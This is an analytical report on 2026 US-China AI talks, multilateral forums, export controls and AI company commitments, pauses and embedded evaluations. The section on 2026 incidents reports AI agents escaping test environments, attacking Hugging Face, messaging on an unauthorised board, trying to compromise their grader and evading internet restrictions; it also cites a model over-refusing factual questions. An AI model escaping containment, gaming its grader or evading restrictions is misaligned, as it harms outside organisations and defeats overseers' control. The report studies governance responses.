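Xi visited Washington from 23 to 25 September 2026. Before the visit, Trump said that AI would be a big topic but that he wanted to leave it "exactly where it is", according to Mint's *US-China set up SI Dialogue to discuss AI incidents*. The two governments nevertheless announced a dialogue and an incident channel, each in its own words. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both texts.

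| | White House | Chinese State Council |
|---|---|---|
| **Name** | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| **Status of the dialogue** | The countries "established" it | The sides "agree on the establishment" of it |
| **Purpose** | To exchange views on risks and benefits | The same |
| **Next meeting** | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| **Incidents** | Agreed to establish a channel for "SI incidents" | Agree to establish a channel for "AI incidents" |

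The most visible difference is the name. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported that, according to the White House, both leaders had agreed to use "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term for AI in general. Mint's *US-China AI hotline?* quoted the Chinese foreign ministry as saying that it "respects the US side's wording", but the ministry went on using its own. The difference would matter if the two sides had to decide what the channel covers. Most researchers reserve "superintelligence" for systems that do not yet exist, so an official who wanted to avoid reporting an accident could argue that the agreement did not apply to it.

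The texts match closely in substance. Both give the dialogue only the task of exchanging views, and neither defines an incident, requires a government to report one or sets a date for opening the channel. AI is one of eight items in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026).

Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official quoted by VOA, thought these modest results might already be close to the most that relations between the two governments would allow. He still thought talks could help both governments understand the risks of advanced AI and build some confidence in each other.

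### What the presidents settled in Shenzhen

The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that on 10 November Bessent said he wanted the two sides to use the next round to compare their methods for testing advanced models before release. He also said that they had agreed on a direct channel for warning each other of serious incidents.

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, during a summit of Asian and Pacific leaders, and discussed AI. It is unclear whether the dialogue held its November round. Press accounts of the trip do not mention a separate session of officials or an exchange of testing methods.

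The accounts of that conversation also differ. According to iDNES.cz's *Americký prezident Donald Trump se svým čínským protějškem Si Ťin-pchingem hovořil*, Trump said in Shenzhen that it would be good to have safeguards "at least on a minimal basis", and that he and Xi had not discussed definitions. The next day he told reporters in Washington that he and Xi would create "joint guardrails". KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) found no detail on what the guardrails would be, when the two sides would negotiate them or how they would apply.

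Bessent gave the most specific version on 20 November, when he told CNBC that the presidents had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions. But the scope of his wording varied, as quoted in The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. He spoke first of "any military decisions", which would include a drone's choice of target, and then of launching a "major military operation", which would not. "Involved" could mean anything from making the decision to watching a screen.

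VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks included the agreement. The closest Chinese statement appears in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), which cites Xinhua's report that Xi wanted the two countries to "ensure that AI remains under human control". That is a general aim, and Xi had said much the same in September. In Lima, both governments had published the commitment on nuclear weapons. The Shenzhen understanding is broader, but it is less certain that both governments believe they agreed to it.

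### What an incident channel needs

The channel is the most practical thing the two governments have agreed to build. It is meant for cases such as AI agents from one country breaking into a power grid or hospital in the other. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher quoted in The Straits Times, pointed out that neither government has a clear way to assure the other that such an intrusion is not a deliberate attack.

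A government can warn its rival only about incidents it knows of. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that both countries would first need rules requiring major AI companies to report serious incidents at home. Existing rules are poorly suited to this. Under California's rules, for example, developers report to the state, so the federal government could hear about an accident from Beijing before it heard from the company responsible.

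The two sides also need a threshold for warning each other. Triolo expects the likeliest trigger to be an AI agent that gains unauthorised access to computers in either country. Chan expects the sides to concentrate on incidents that do serious physical or economic harm. Triolo's trigger would produce early warnings but many false alarms, while Chan's might produce a warning only after, for example, a hospital had shut down. Melanie Sisson, also at Brookings, would separate research accidents from deliberate attacks with AI, and would quickly refer anything that touched nuclear command to the two leaders.

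The channel also needs someone to answer it, but EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found no public statement about who would staff it or what would follow an alert. Staffing it is difficult because, according to Asia Society, the people in both countries who understand advanced models lack authority, while those with authority cannot evaluate the models. The American government's best civilian testers work at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which cannot compel a company to do anything. In April 2026 the White House removed CAISI's new director after four days because he had worked for Anthropic. In June, officials reportedly told the center to stop publishing its evaluations while they put a new executive order into effect. That order gives security agencies the lead in a classified review of models' cyber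 abilities, with up to 30 days of access before release, but developers take part voluntarily. China has many interested agencies, but none has clear authority to evaluate models.

Finally, a useful warning can give away secrets. To convince Beijing that an intrusion was an accident, Washington might have to reveal which model was involved, what it could do and which weakness it had exploited. Triolo thinks the channel's durability will depend on how the two sides protect such information.

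An example with invented numbers shows how these requirements depend on one another. Suppose China detects an American AI system in its power grid and thinks there is a 30% chance that it got there by accident. Suppose Washington would send a warning after 80% of accidents, and a false one after 10% of deliberate attacks, to disguise them. A warning would then raise China's estimate of the chance of an accident to 77%. If Washington would send false warnings after half of its attacks, the estimate would rise only to 41%. Technical evidence that is hard to fake makes a warning more credible, but governments most want to keep that evidence secret.

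If no warning arrives, China's estimate of the chance of an accident falls from 30% to about 9%, because China now expects to be warned of accidents. This is dangerous if Washington is silent only because a company has not yet reported the problem. A channel without good domestic reporting could therefore make an accident look more like an attack than having no channel would.

In *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, Godek and Elmgren propose a standing body that would agree on definitions, exchange information routinely, set notification procedures and review incidents. They model it on the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement, under which American and Chinese officers discuss safety at sea. In their view, such talks last when meetings are regular, the scope is narrow and both sides see some value in them. But China suspended the maritime talks in August 2022, after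 the Speaker of the House of Representatives visited Taiwan, and did not resume them until 2024. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, the Chinese defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. In September 2026 the two armed forces agreed to conclude a separate memorandum on crisis communication.

### What the multilateral bodies require

Talks between Washington and Beijing exclude everyone else, including the European Union. The EU takes part in most of the larger forums, but those forums require little of the United States and China.

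| | What members must do | United States and China | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| **AI summits** | Nothing binding | Both signed at Bletchley and Delhi; only China signed in Paris | Signed alongside its member states |
| **Network of AI safety institutes** | Nothing binding; members compare tests | The United States was a founding member; China is outside | Founding member, through the AI Office |
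| **Council of Europe convention** | Protect human rights, democracy and the rule of law when AI is used | The United States signed in 2024 without ratifying; China did not negotiate it | Helped negotiate it and signed |
| **UN scientific panel and dialogue** | Nothing; the panel reports and governments discuss | China supported the panel's appointment; the United States voted against | No vote of its own; its members vote |
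| **World AI Cooperation Organization** | No limits on developers in the 2025 proposal | A Chinese proposal | No special role in the proposal |

The summits began at Bletchley Park in Britain in November 2023, where 28 countries and the European Union declared that advanced AI could cause serious, even catastrophic, harm. In Seoul the following May, governments went further and promised to work on thresholds at which a model's risks would become severe. China attended but did not sign that statement. In Paris in February 2025, the hosts put more weight on investment and access, and the American vice president, JD Vance, attacked excessive regulation. In Delhi a year later, more than 80 countries endorsed the declaration, including the United States and China. The number of signatures grew as the safety content shrank, which is what Downs and colleagues would expect of promises that nobody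 enforces.

The network of safety institutes does more technical work. Its members have run the same tests on the same models and compared the results, which can show, for instance, that a model behaves less safely in one language than in another. The partial standard described earlier might begin with joint testing of this kind. But the network started in 2024 with governments that already trusted each other, so it has not shown that rivals could test models together. Several members have also moved away from the word "safety". The American institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and the British one became the AI Security Institute.

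Only the Council of Europe's convention imposes legal duties. The Council is a human rights organisation with 46 members, separate from the European Union. Countries that ratify its convention must assess AI's risks to human rights and give people a way to complain. The duties apply directly to public authorities, but each country may choose how to deal with private companies. National security is exempt. A conference of the parties follows up on compliance, but there is no court to enforce it. The European Union intends to meet its obligations through the AI Act, so ratification would require little more of it. The convention was not meant to slow the race to develop AI, and it would not stop anyone from training a model.

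In August 2025 the United Nations General Assembly created a scientific panel of 40 experts and a yearly Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The panel summarises evidence about civilian AI but may not prescribe policy. It could still reduce uncertainty about where danger begins, which kept students from cooperating successfully in Barrett and Dannenberg's experiments. That would require both Washington and Beijing to accept its conclusions, and the American government voted against the panel's appointment in February 2026. VOA reported that in Shenzhen Trump repeated his opposition to "any form of globalist regulation".

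China presents itself as a supporter of such institutions. According to Project Syndicate, its delegation in Geneva called for a larger role for the United Nations. In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, with headquarters planned for Shanghai. The plan stressed access to technology for developing countries and respect for national sovereignty. Many governments want access more than rules, so the organisation could attract members without Beijing accepting any limits on Chinese developers.

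The United States has signed agreements most readily when it was the host. It and China both signed the Carolina Principles for Emerging Technologies at a 2026 meeting of the G20 group of large economies in North Carolina, according to Domino Theory's *Where the U.S. and China Stand on AI Safety*.

### Export controls and the aim to lead

Both governments kept competing while they talked. The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. In late 2026, the most advanced chip Chinese buyers could get with a licence was the H200, a generation behind Nvidia's best. On 16 November, three days before the presidents met in Shenzhen, the Commerce Department tightened the rules again, including those on overseas data centres where Chinese companies rent computing power.

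These controls obstruct an agreement by convincing Chinese officials that American talk of safety is another way to hold China back. They also make China more likely to build its own chips, as Trump acknowledged on his return. Bessent reported that China was ordering few H200s while it developed alternatives, though he thought China was many years behind. If Chinese production grows, inspectors will no longer be able to count most new chips at a few factories in allied countries, which will make verification harder.

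China would also like relief from the controls more than any other concession. In *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) advise excluding the controls from the talks, along with open-source policy and access to American models, so that experts can exchange technical practices without a negotiation. This would have avoided the argument in Geneva, but it would also limit what the talks could achieve. China could share a testing method without getting anything in return, but it would probably want something for limiting development, and chips are the most obvious thing Washington could offer.

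Each government has also said that it intends to lead. The American plan of July 2025 is titled *Winning the Race*, and China's national plan of 2017 aimed to make the country the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. Bessent argued in November that keeping American laboratories ahead was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. Before the May summit, Aalok Mehta of CSIS told the Los Angeles Times that American policymakers gave almost no support to formal talks with China because they saw a winner-takes-all race, which corresponds to the prisoner's dilemma described earlier.

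The United States and China may have different goals. Scott Kennedy, also of CSIS, says that the United States concentrates on AGI and China on spreading AI through its economy, for example in factories and robots. A document from an unofficial dialogue, published by the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations (2026), pairs the American plan with China's "AI Plus" initiative, which aims to spread AI in this way. If Kennedy is right, China would give up little by accepting a limit on the most advanced training. But Remler doubts that China's position is a choice, since leading Chinese laboratories have complained that they lack the compute to compete at the frontier. If China is holding back because it lacks chips, it might pursue AGI once it has them. Only verification could settle the suspicion in Washington, described by Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, that China's public focus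 on applications hides a secret AGI programme.

### Whether governance needs a crisis

Chatham House, a London think tank, concludes that substantive and durable governance of AI may come only in response to a crisis. It expects governments to act when doing nothing is clearly worse for them than coordinating, and gives four reasons why they will not act earlier. First, the United States has no incentive to bind its own industry, and China cannot accept outside access to confidential models. Second, international institutions cannot enforce rules against either country. Third, private companies know far more than their regulators and have far more money. Britain gave its AI Safety Institute £100 million over two years, which Chatham House says is less than the major laboratories spend in a week. Fourth, governments no longer agree on basic facts or on whom to trust to establish those facts.

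Much of what happened in 2026 fits this argument, since each step toward cooperation followed an alarm. The agreement to resume talks came a few weeks after the announcement of Mythos. AI agents broke out of company tests during the summer, and in September the two governments agreed on an incident channel. Trump announced joint guardrails in November, after technology outages in the United States had led him to replace the White House cyber director.

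There were other reasons for the timing, though. Trump and Xi met three times between May and November, mainly about trade, and leaders who meet that often need something to announce. The Lima understanding of 2024 did not follow any AI disaster. Governments seem able to reach agreements without a crisis when they have to give up little, and none of the 2026 agreements required them to give up much. The events of those months therefore support the modest claim that a scare can lead governments to start talks. They are weak evidence about whether a disaster would produce binding rules, because none of the scares was a disaster on the scale that Chatham House has in mind.

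Nuclear history is a better test of that. The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 helped produce a hotline and the 1963 test ban, but Washington and Moscow had been negotiating about tests since 1958. Hiroshima was a greater shock, but the Baruch Plan that followed it failed. A crisis appears to help most when negotiators already have something to sign. If so, the preparatory work that Asia Society recommends, such as agreeing on definitions and building agencies able to test models, would decide whether governments could use a crisis to reach an agreement.

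A crisis could also drive rivals apart, as RAND's exercise on a global cyberattack suggested. The lack of agreed facts, Chatham House's last reason, would do the most damage then. Washington and Beijing would have to establish what had happened while systems were still failing, with each suspecting the other and neither willing to open its laboratories. The joint review of incidents that Godek and Elmgren propose would let them practice on smaller accidents first.

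## The record of dealings between AI firms

American AI companies have cooperated with one another more often than the American and Chinese governments have, but mostly when they had to give up little. A company gives up much less by warning others of a security flaw than by delaying its next model, and cooperation is rarer when companies must give up more.

### Shared warnings and joint tests

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for safety research, in July 2023. Amazon and Meta joined a year later. In March 2025 the Forum announced that its members had agreed to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities in frontier models. Such sharing is close to what Keohane calls harmony, because a company can usually pass on news of an attack without losing customers, and it gets useful warnings in return. Members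 still decide what to share.

In mid-2025 OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own safety tests on the other's released models, with some of the usual safeguards switched off, and both published their results that August. Anthropic found OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 more willing than its own models to help with harmful requests. OpenAI found that Claude models refused up to 70% of the questions in a test of factual accuracy, while some OpenAI models answered more and made more mistakes. Rivals can therefore criticize each other's products publicly and keep working together. But neither company let the other see its unreleased work, and neither had promised to withdraw a model that did badly.

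### The White House and Seoul commitments

In July 2023 seven companies made eight voluntary commitments to the Biden White House. They promised, among other things, to have outsiders test their models before release and to protect model weights (the numbers a model learns in training) from theft. Nine more companies joined later.

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) turned the eight commitments into a detailed scoring scheme and graded all 16 companies on what they had disclosed. OpenAI came first with 83%, but the average was a little over half. For protecting model weights, the average was 17%, and 11 companies scored zero. A company with excellent but secret security would also have scored zero, so the study measures what companies disclose better than what they do. A competitor deciding whether to trust these companies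 also has to rely largely on what they disclose.

In the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, made in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies each agreed to publish a framework with thresholds for intolerable risk. Each promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if it could not keep the model's risks below those thresholds. However, each company sets its own thresholds and judges whether its models have reached them.

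By March 2025, a month after the deadline, twelve companies had such frameworks, according to METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) graded the twelve on 65 criteria drawn from risk management in safety-critical industries. Scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that matched the best of the twelve on every criterion would have scored 52%. The frameworks generally did not specify which capabilities would make the company pause development. The Seoul text did not ask for most of what the criteria cover, so a company could score low without breaking its promise. The low scores do suggest that the promise was fairly easy to keep, as Downs and colleagues would expect when nobody enforces one.

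Nobody rules on disputed cases either. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published safety information about it only weeks later. Sixty British politicians accused the company of breaking the Seoul commitments. Google said it was honouring them, and the dispute went no further.

Anthropic had made a stronger promise on its own. In its Responsible Scaling Policy of 2023, it said it would pause the training of more powerful models if its safeguards fell behind, whatever its rivals did. In February 2026 it dropped this pledge, which it could do without anyone's consent. It would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors.

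### The incidents and pauses of 2026

Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements*, a law firm's guide, gives more detail on the Hugging Face incident. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit software flaws. About 1,200 agents, most of them running an unreleased research model, escaped from their closed environment. Besides attacking Hugging Face, they exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unauthorised message board and tried to compromise the system that was grading them. Anthropic then disclosed that its own models had escaped from cybersecurity tests into outside organisations' systems, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*.

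OpenAI and Anthropic both slowed down. In August OpenAI announced a two-week pause in the reinforcement learning that prepares its latest models for release, and it delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August. Anthropic halted outside cyber evaluations and paused some of its riskier reinforcement learning for several weeks. After another OpenAI agent got round restrictions on its internet access in September, the company paused training and tool use for its most capable models, and it later shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra.

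These pauses cost money, and no law or agreement required them. But each company was repairing its own faults, and neither made its pause depend on what the other did, so the pauses are weak evidence that the two would keep an agreement with each other. Fear of legal action may also have contributed. In November California sued OpenAI. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reported that the state's attorney general called the Hugging Face attack one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". State attorneys general had also obtained safety commitments from OpenAI when it restructured. Unlike the White House and Seoul promises, these commitments are backed by state law officers. The campaign group Not For Private Gain (2026) argues that they cover exactly the kind of decisions that led to the attack.

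### What company leaders promised in September

Staff at AI companies signed an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". On 12 September, Amodei (2026) took up the phrase in *We Must Pace the Frontier* and proposed three steps. First, companies would admit "embedded evaluators", outsiders with nearly the same access as employees, to check whether the companies follow their own safety practices. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on common standards and limits on the pace of development. Finally, democratic governments would try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed only to the first step.

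Amodei said he changed course because AI had begun to speed up AI development, and because he feared that within 6 to 12 months a swarm like the one that attacked Hugging Face could take over much of the internet. He still thought the pause proposed in 2023 would have achieved little, because the models of that time were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers of later ones. But he thought an extra year or two would be useful now, because current models misbehave in ways worth studying.

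Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed that the industry should pace itself and promised evaluators the same access. Elon Musk, who runs xAI, wrote "Dario is right", but Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that this committed him to no particular policy. *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* (Miller, 2026) reports that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed a version of the proposal within hours. Mark Zuckerberg implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary, pointing out that Meta had delayed one of its own models over safety and security concerns. Only two companies had made a specific promise, which was to give evaluators access.

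### Embedded evaluators in practice

Anthropic named the consultancy Accenture as its first embedded evaluator. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in AI safety over five years. Anthropic pays Accenture for the work, and the two already ran a joint business group. In an open letter cited by Tom's Guide, a group of evaluators argued that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess. Anthropic has also discussed pilots with non-profits that would cover their own costs.

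OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, named four assessors. The terms below come mainly from *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, in which the blogger thezvi quotes the companies' announcements.

| Assessor | What it examines | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| **Apollo Research** | Whether models secretly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would notice | Six people for four months; restrictions on using what employees say |
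| **METR** | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Narrower than METR had proposed |
| **Transluce** | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests, which check that a model does what its developers intend | Six weeks; no publication of results on internal-only models |
| **Goodfire** | What happens inside models during training | Reports mainly to OpenAI's researchers |

None of the four assessors is to check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices, which was the main purpose of Amodei's proposal. They also cannot read the company's internal messages. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, told NPR (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026) that only two of them seemed free to talk to employees. She said such conversations help evaluators find their blind spots. OpenAI replied that no standards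 for embedded evaluation exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen the arrangement.

Apollo Research obtained some protection in its work with OpenAI. Its paper *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) stresses Apollo's right to explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but may not ask it to remove a finding just because it is unfavourable. That should help readers distinguish an evaluation that found no problems from one that did not search fully.

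Outside evaluations depend as much on employees' willingness to talk as on the contract. In October OpenAI dismissed three employees for mishandling sensitive information, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*. Two of them believed they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputed. Whoever is right, their colleagues may now be more careful about what they tell evaluators.

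Time also limits outside investigations. The team that investigated the Hugging Face attack had six days on site. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that the team had so much material that it delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement it considered significantly worse than that of human researchers. The magazine's parent company is suing OpenAI, but the investigators acknowledged this in their own report.

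An earlier METR study at Anthropic shows what deeper access can produce. METR reviewed internal data, interviewed staff and reported in November that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast as a year before. thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* gives METR's range as 1.3 to 3 times the pace of March 2024 to October 2025. Anthropic let METR publish the finding, although it was awkward for the company because its chief executive was calling for a slower industry. The finding does not show that he broke a promise, since METR did much of the work before he wrote his essay.

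Anthropic removed parts of the METR report, including some of the findings that most influenced METR's view of the risk. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that publishing what drove the speed-up would have shown others how to go faster. He accepted that the cuts made METR's work harder to check. Coe and Vaynman describe the same conflict between openness and security in arms control.

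### Anthropic's six-week delay

Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* on 30 November that Anthropic had postponed its next model's pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, from November to January to protect the model's weights and improve its alignment. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reports that Anthropic would wait longer if it was not satisfied by January. The company had also moved dozens of technical staff to safety work and was moving more than 100 others.

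The second measure concerns recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop their own successors without human involvement. After training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will wait 14 days before using it for research on making future models more capable, though it may use the model for safety research during that time. Amodei wants Congress to require every frontier developer to wait 60 to 90 days.

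The Swedish mathematician Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers a 14-day wait absurdly short. He assumes, optimistically in his view, that six more generations of Claude would follow once self-improvement took off. The waits would then total 84 days. The proposed legal minimum would add 360 to 540 days, close to the extra year or two Amodei hoped for in September.

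A six-week delay is also small relative to METR's estimate of Anthropic's speed. If the company lost six weeks of progress every year and otherwise kept developing at twice the earlier pace, it would still average nearly 1.8 times that pace. The actual loss would be smaller, because smaller-scale research continues during the delay. The delay may still considerably weaken Anthropic's competitive position, since six weeks would use up half of a three-month lead over a rival. Amodei called the delay "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

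Competitors did not visibly match the delay. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 in November before putting further frontier releases on hold. A company may finish a model months before releasing it, so a release is weak evidence about current training. Google could have slowed its research without anyone outside noticing. For the same reason, Anthropic would find it hard to tell whether others were holding back.

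Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders want to go much further than Amodei. Their bill would ban AI too powerful for humans to control, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*. Amodei rejects a ban or a full pause because he thinks authoritarian states might then build the technology first.

### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Sundar Pichai of Google, Amodei, Zuckerberg, Musk, Greg Brockman of OpenAI and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. It is the widest American agreement, but it does not address the pace of AI development. Business Standard's *US AI accord* describes four layers of oversight. Each company monitors its models for dangerous abilities and unintended hacking, and an internal team checks that this monitoring works. An outside auditor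 or evaluator then assesses the controls, and an independent board committee receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

The Accord is voluntary. Trump called it "morally binding", but it has no penalties, and each company can choose its own auditor and testing method. If auditors only confirm that a company has a system of controls, the Accord could fail as Responsible Care did. Zuckerberg, who had seen no need for a general slowdown, praised the Accord as "a significant positive step". Trump opposes slowing down because he wants to stay ahead of China, so this may have been the strongest text that both he and the companies would sign.

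The signatories had no deadlines until 3 December, when they met administration officials and agreed on those listed in Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. By the end of 2026 each company is to form its internal team, hire an auditor and announce how it will introduce the controls. Minimum internal standards are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies "will aim" to have a board committee review compliance by the same date. Outsiders will be able to see whether a company has hired an auditor, but this will reveal little about what the auditor may inspect. OpenAI already presents its four assessors as part of its work under the Accord.

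### Chinese and European companies

In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, signed safety commitments drawn up by a Chinese industry alliance. They promised, much as American companies had, to set up safety teams and test their models for weaknesses. In Europe, Mistral has signed the European Union's code of practice. Meta refused to sign it, and xAI accepted only the chapter on safety and security.

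The signatories of the Seoul commitments include the Chinese developer Zhipu and France's Mistral as well as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. But each company made its promises to the public, and none gained the right to inspect another or took on a duty to slow down if another did. Neither Zhipu nor Mistral was among the twelve companies that METR counted as having published frontier AI safety policies. No American developer has publicly agreed with a Chinese one that each will restrain itself if the other does.

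Amodei's plan gives Chinese companies little reason to slow down. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that he wants to tighten restrictions on chips for China and stop others from training models on the answers of American ones. China's Global Times called the proposal an attempt to "exclude China from the global AI governance system", as quoted in Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. A Chinese developer that slowed down under this plan would give up progress and still lack chips. Amodei's position also makes sense, since a slower American industry would need some other way to keep its lead, and this leaves the two sides with little to trade.

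### The antitrust problem

Even American companies may be unable to agree lawfully on a slower pace. Section 1 of the Sherman Act forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Holland & Knight explains that courts usually apply a "rule of reason", weighing an agreement's benefits against the harm to competition. They condemn some agreements per se, without this weighing, including price-fixing and agreements between competitors whose sole purpose is to restrict output. A court could treat a joint slowdown the same way, and a good safety reason would then probably not make it lawful.

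In 1978 the US Supreme Court rejected an engineers' society's argument that its ban on competitive bidding protected the public from cheap and dangerous work, ruling that competitors may not decide for themselves that competition is harmful. European law poses a similar risk. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million because they had agreed with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust beyond the legal minimum. Those companies were holding back a technology that protected people, but the case shows that a deal on technical development can be a cartel even if it does not fix prices, and why regulators are wary when competitors meet to decide how much safety is enough.

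The table applies these principles to agreements that AI companies might make. No court has yet ruled on such an agreement, so the entries are estimates.

| Arrangement | Legal risk in the United States |
|---|---|
| **Each company sets its own pace and admits evaluators** | Low, because competitors have agreed on nothing |
| **Companies share security warnings or fund joint safety research** | Fairly low, if they keep prices and release plans out of it |
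| **Companies set common tests that models must pass before release** | Higher, because they affect when a rival can sell |
| **Companies jointly cap compute or delay training** | Highest, as a possible restriction of output |
| **Congress imposes the same limit on all of them** | Low, because the companies are obeying a law |

The wording and substance of an agreement between AI companies both affect its legal risk. Holland & Knight contrasts a promise to slow down collectively with a promise to invest jointly in safety research while each company sets its own timetable. The second is legally much safer, but it leaves every company free to race.

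The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission have given little guidance on collaboration between competitors. In December 2024 they withdrew guidelines on which kinds were unlikely to cause trouble. According to *The “Safety” Cartel*, in the newsletter aicentral, they asked for views on a replacement in February 2026 but did not issue one after comments closed in May. AI companies have since asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption that would let them coordinate a slowdown. The Trump administration dismissed the request as "moat-digging", according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*.

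A more sympathetic administration would not remove all the risk, because private parties can sue too. AP's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI* (2026) reports that in September subscribers accused Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, as Musk's AI company is now called, of illegally agreeing to slow development. A successful antitrust plaintiff can recover three times its losses. The companies' public support for pacing does not prove that they agreed on anything, but the threat of such claims gives their lawyers a reason to stop them from working together. An act of Congress would be the surest protection, and companies may lawfully lobby for one together.

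### Whether pacing protects incumbents

The administration's "moat" is a barrier protecting established companies from challengers. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, likewise call the request for an exemption a ruse. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, says that incumbents with large legal departments get to write the rules aimed at frontier developers and keep others out. He also complains that Amodei has no plan for restraining the officials who would hold a "kill switch". Amodei wrote in his September essay, while Anthropic was preparing to go public, that coordinated pacing would buy time "without sacrificing commercial advantage".

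His defenders can point out that the law he proposes would cover only companies at or near the frontier, so a start-up that builds products on other companies' models would be exempt. States could pass stricter rules in many areas, and companies that complied with the law would still be liable for harm caused by carelessness. Anthropic's own delay also reduces its lead without binding anyone else. These points answer the complaint about small companies better than the one about challengers, because a company that had just raised enough money to reach the frontier would be subject to all the rules as soon as it got there.

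The effect on challengers also depends on the kind of limit. Suppose one company is six months ahead of another. If a rule makes both develop at half speed, the follower needs a year to reach the leader's present level, and by then the leader has advanced too. If both must instead stop at a given level of capability until they meet a safety standard, the follower can catch up while the leader waits, as in Fudenberg and Koh's pacing pattern. Amodei's proposals include both kinds of limit. A challenger has more reason to fear a limit on speed, unless the incumbents also write the safety standard.
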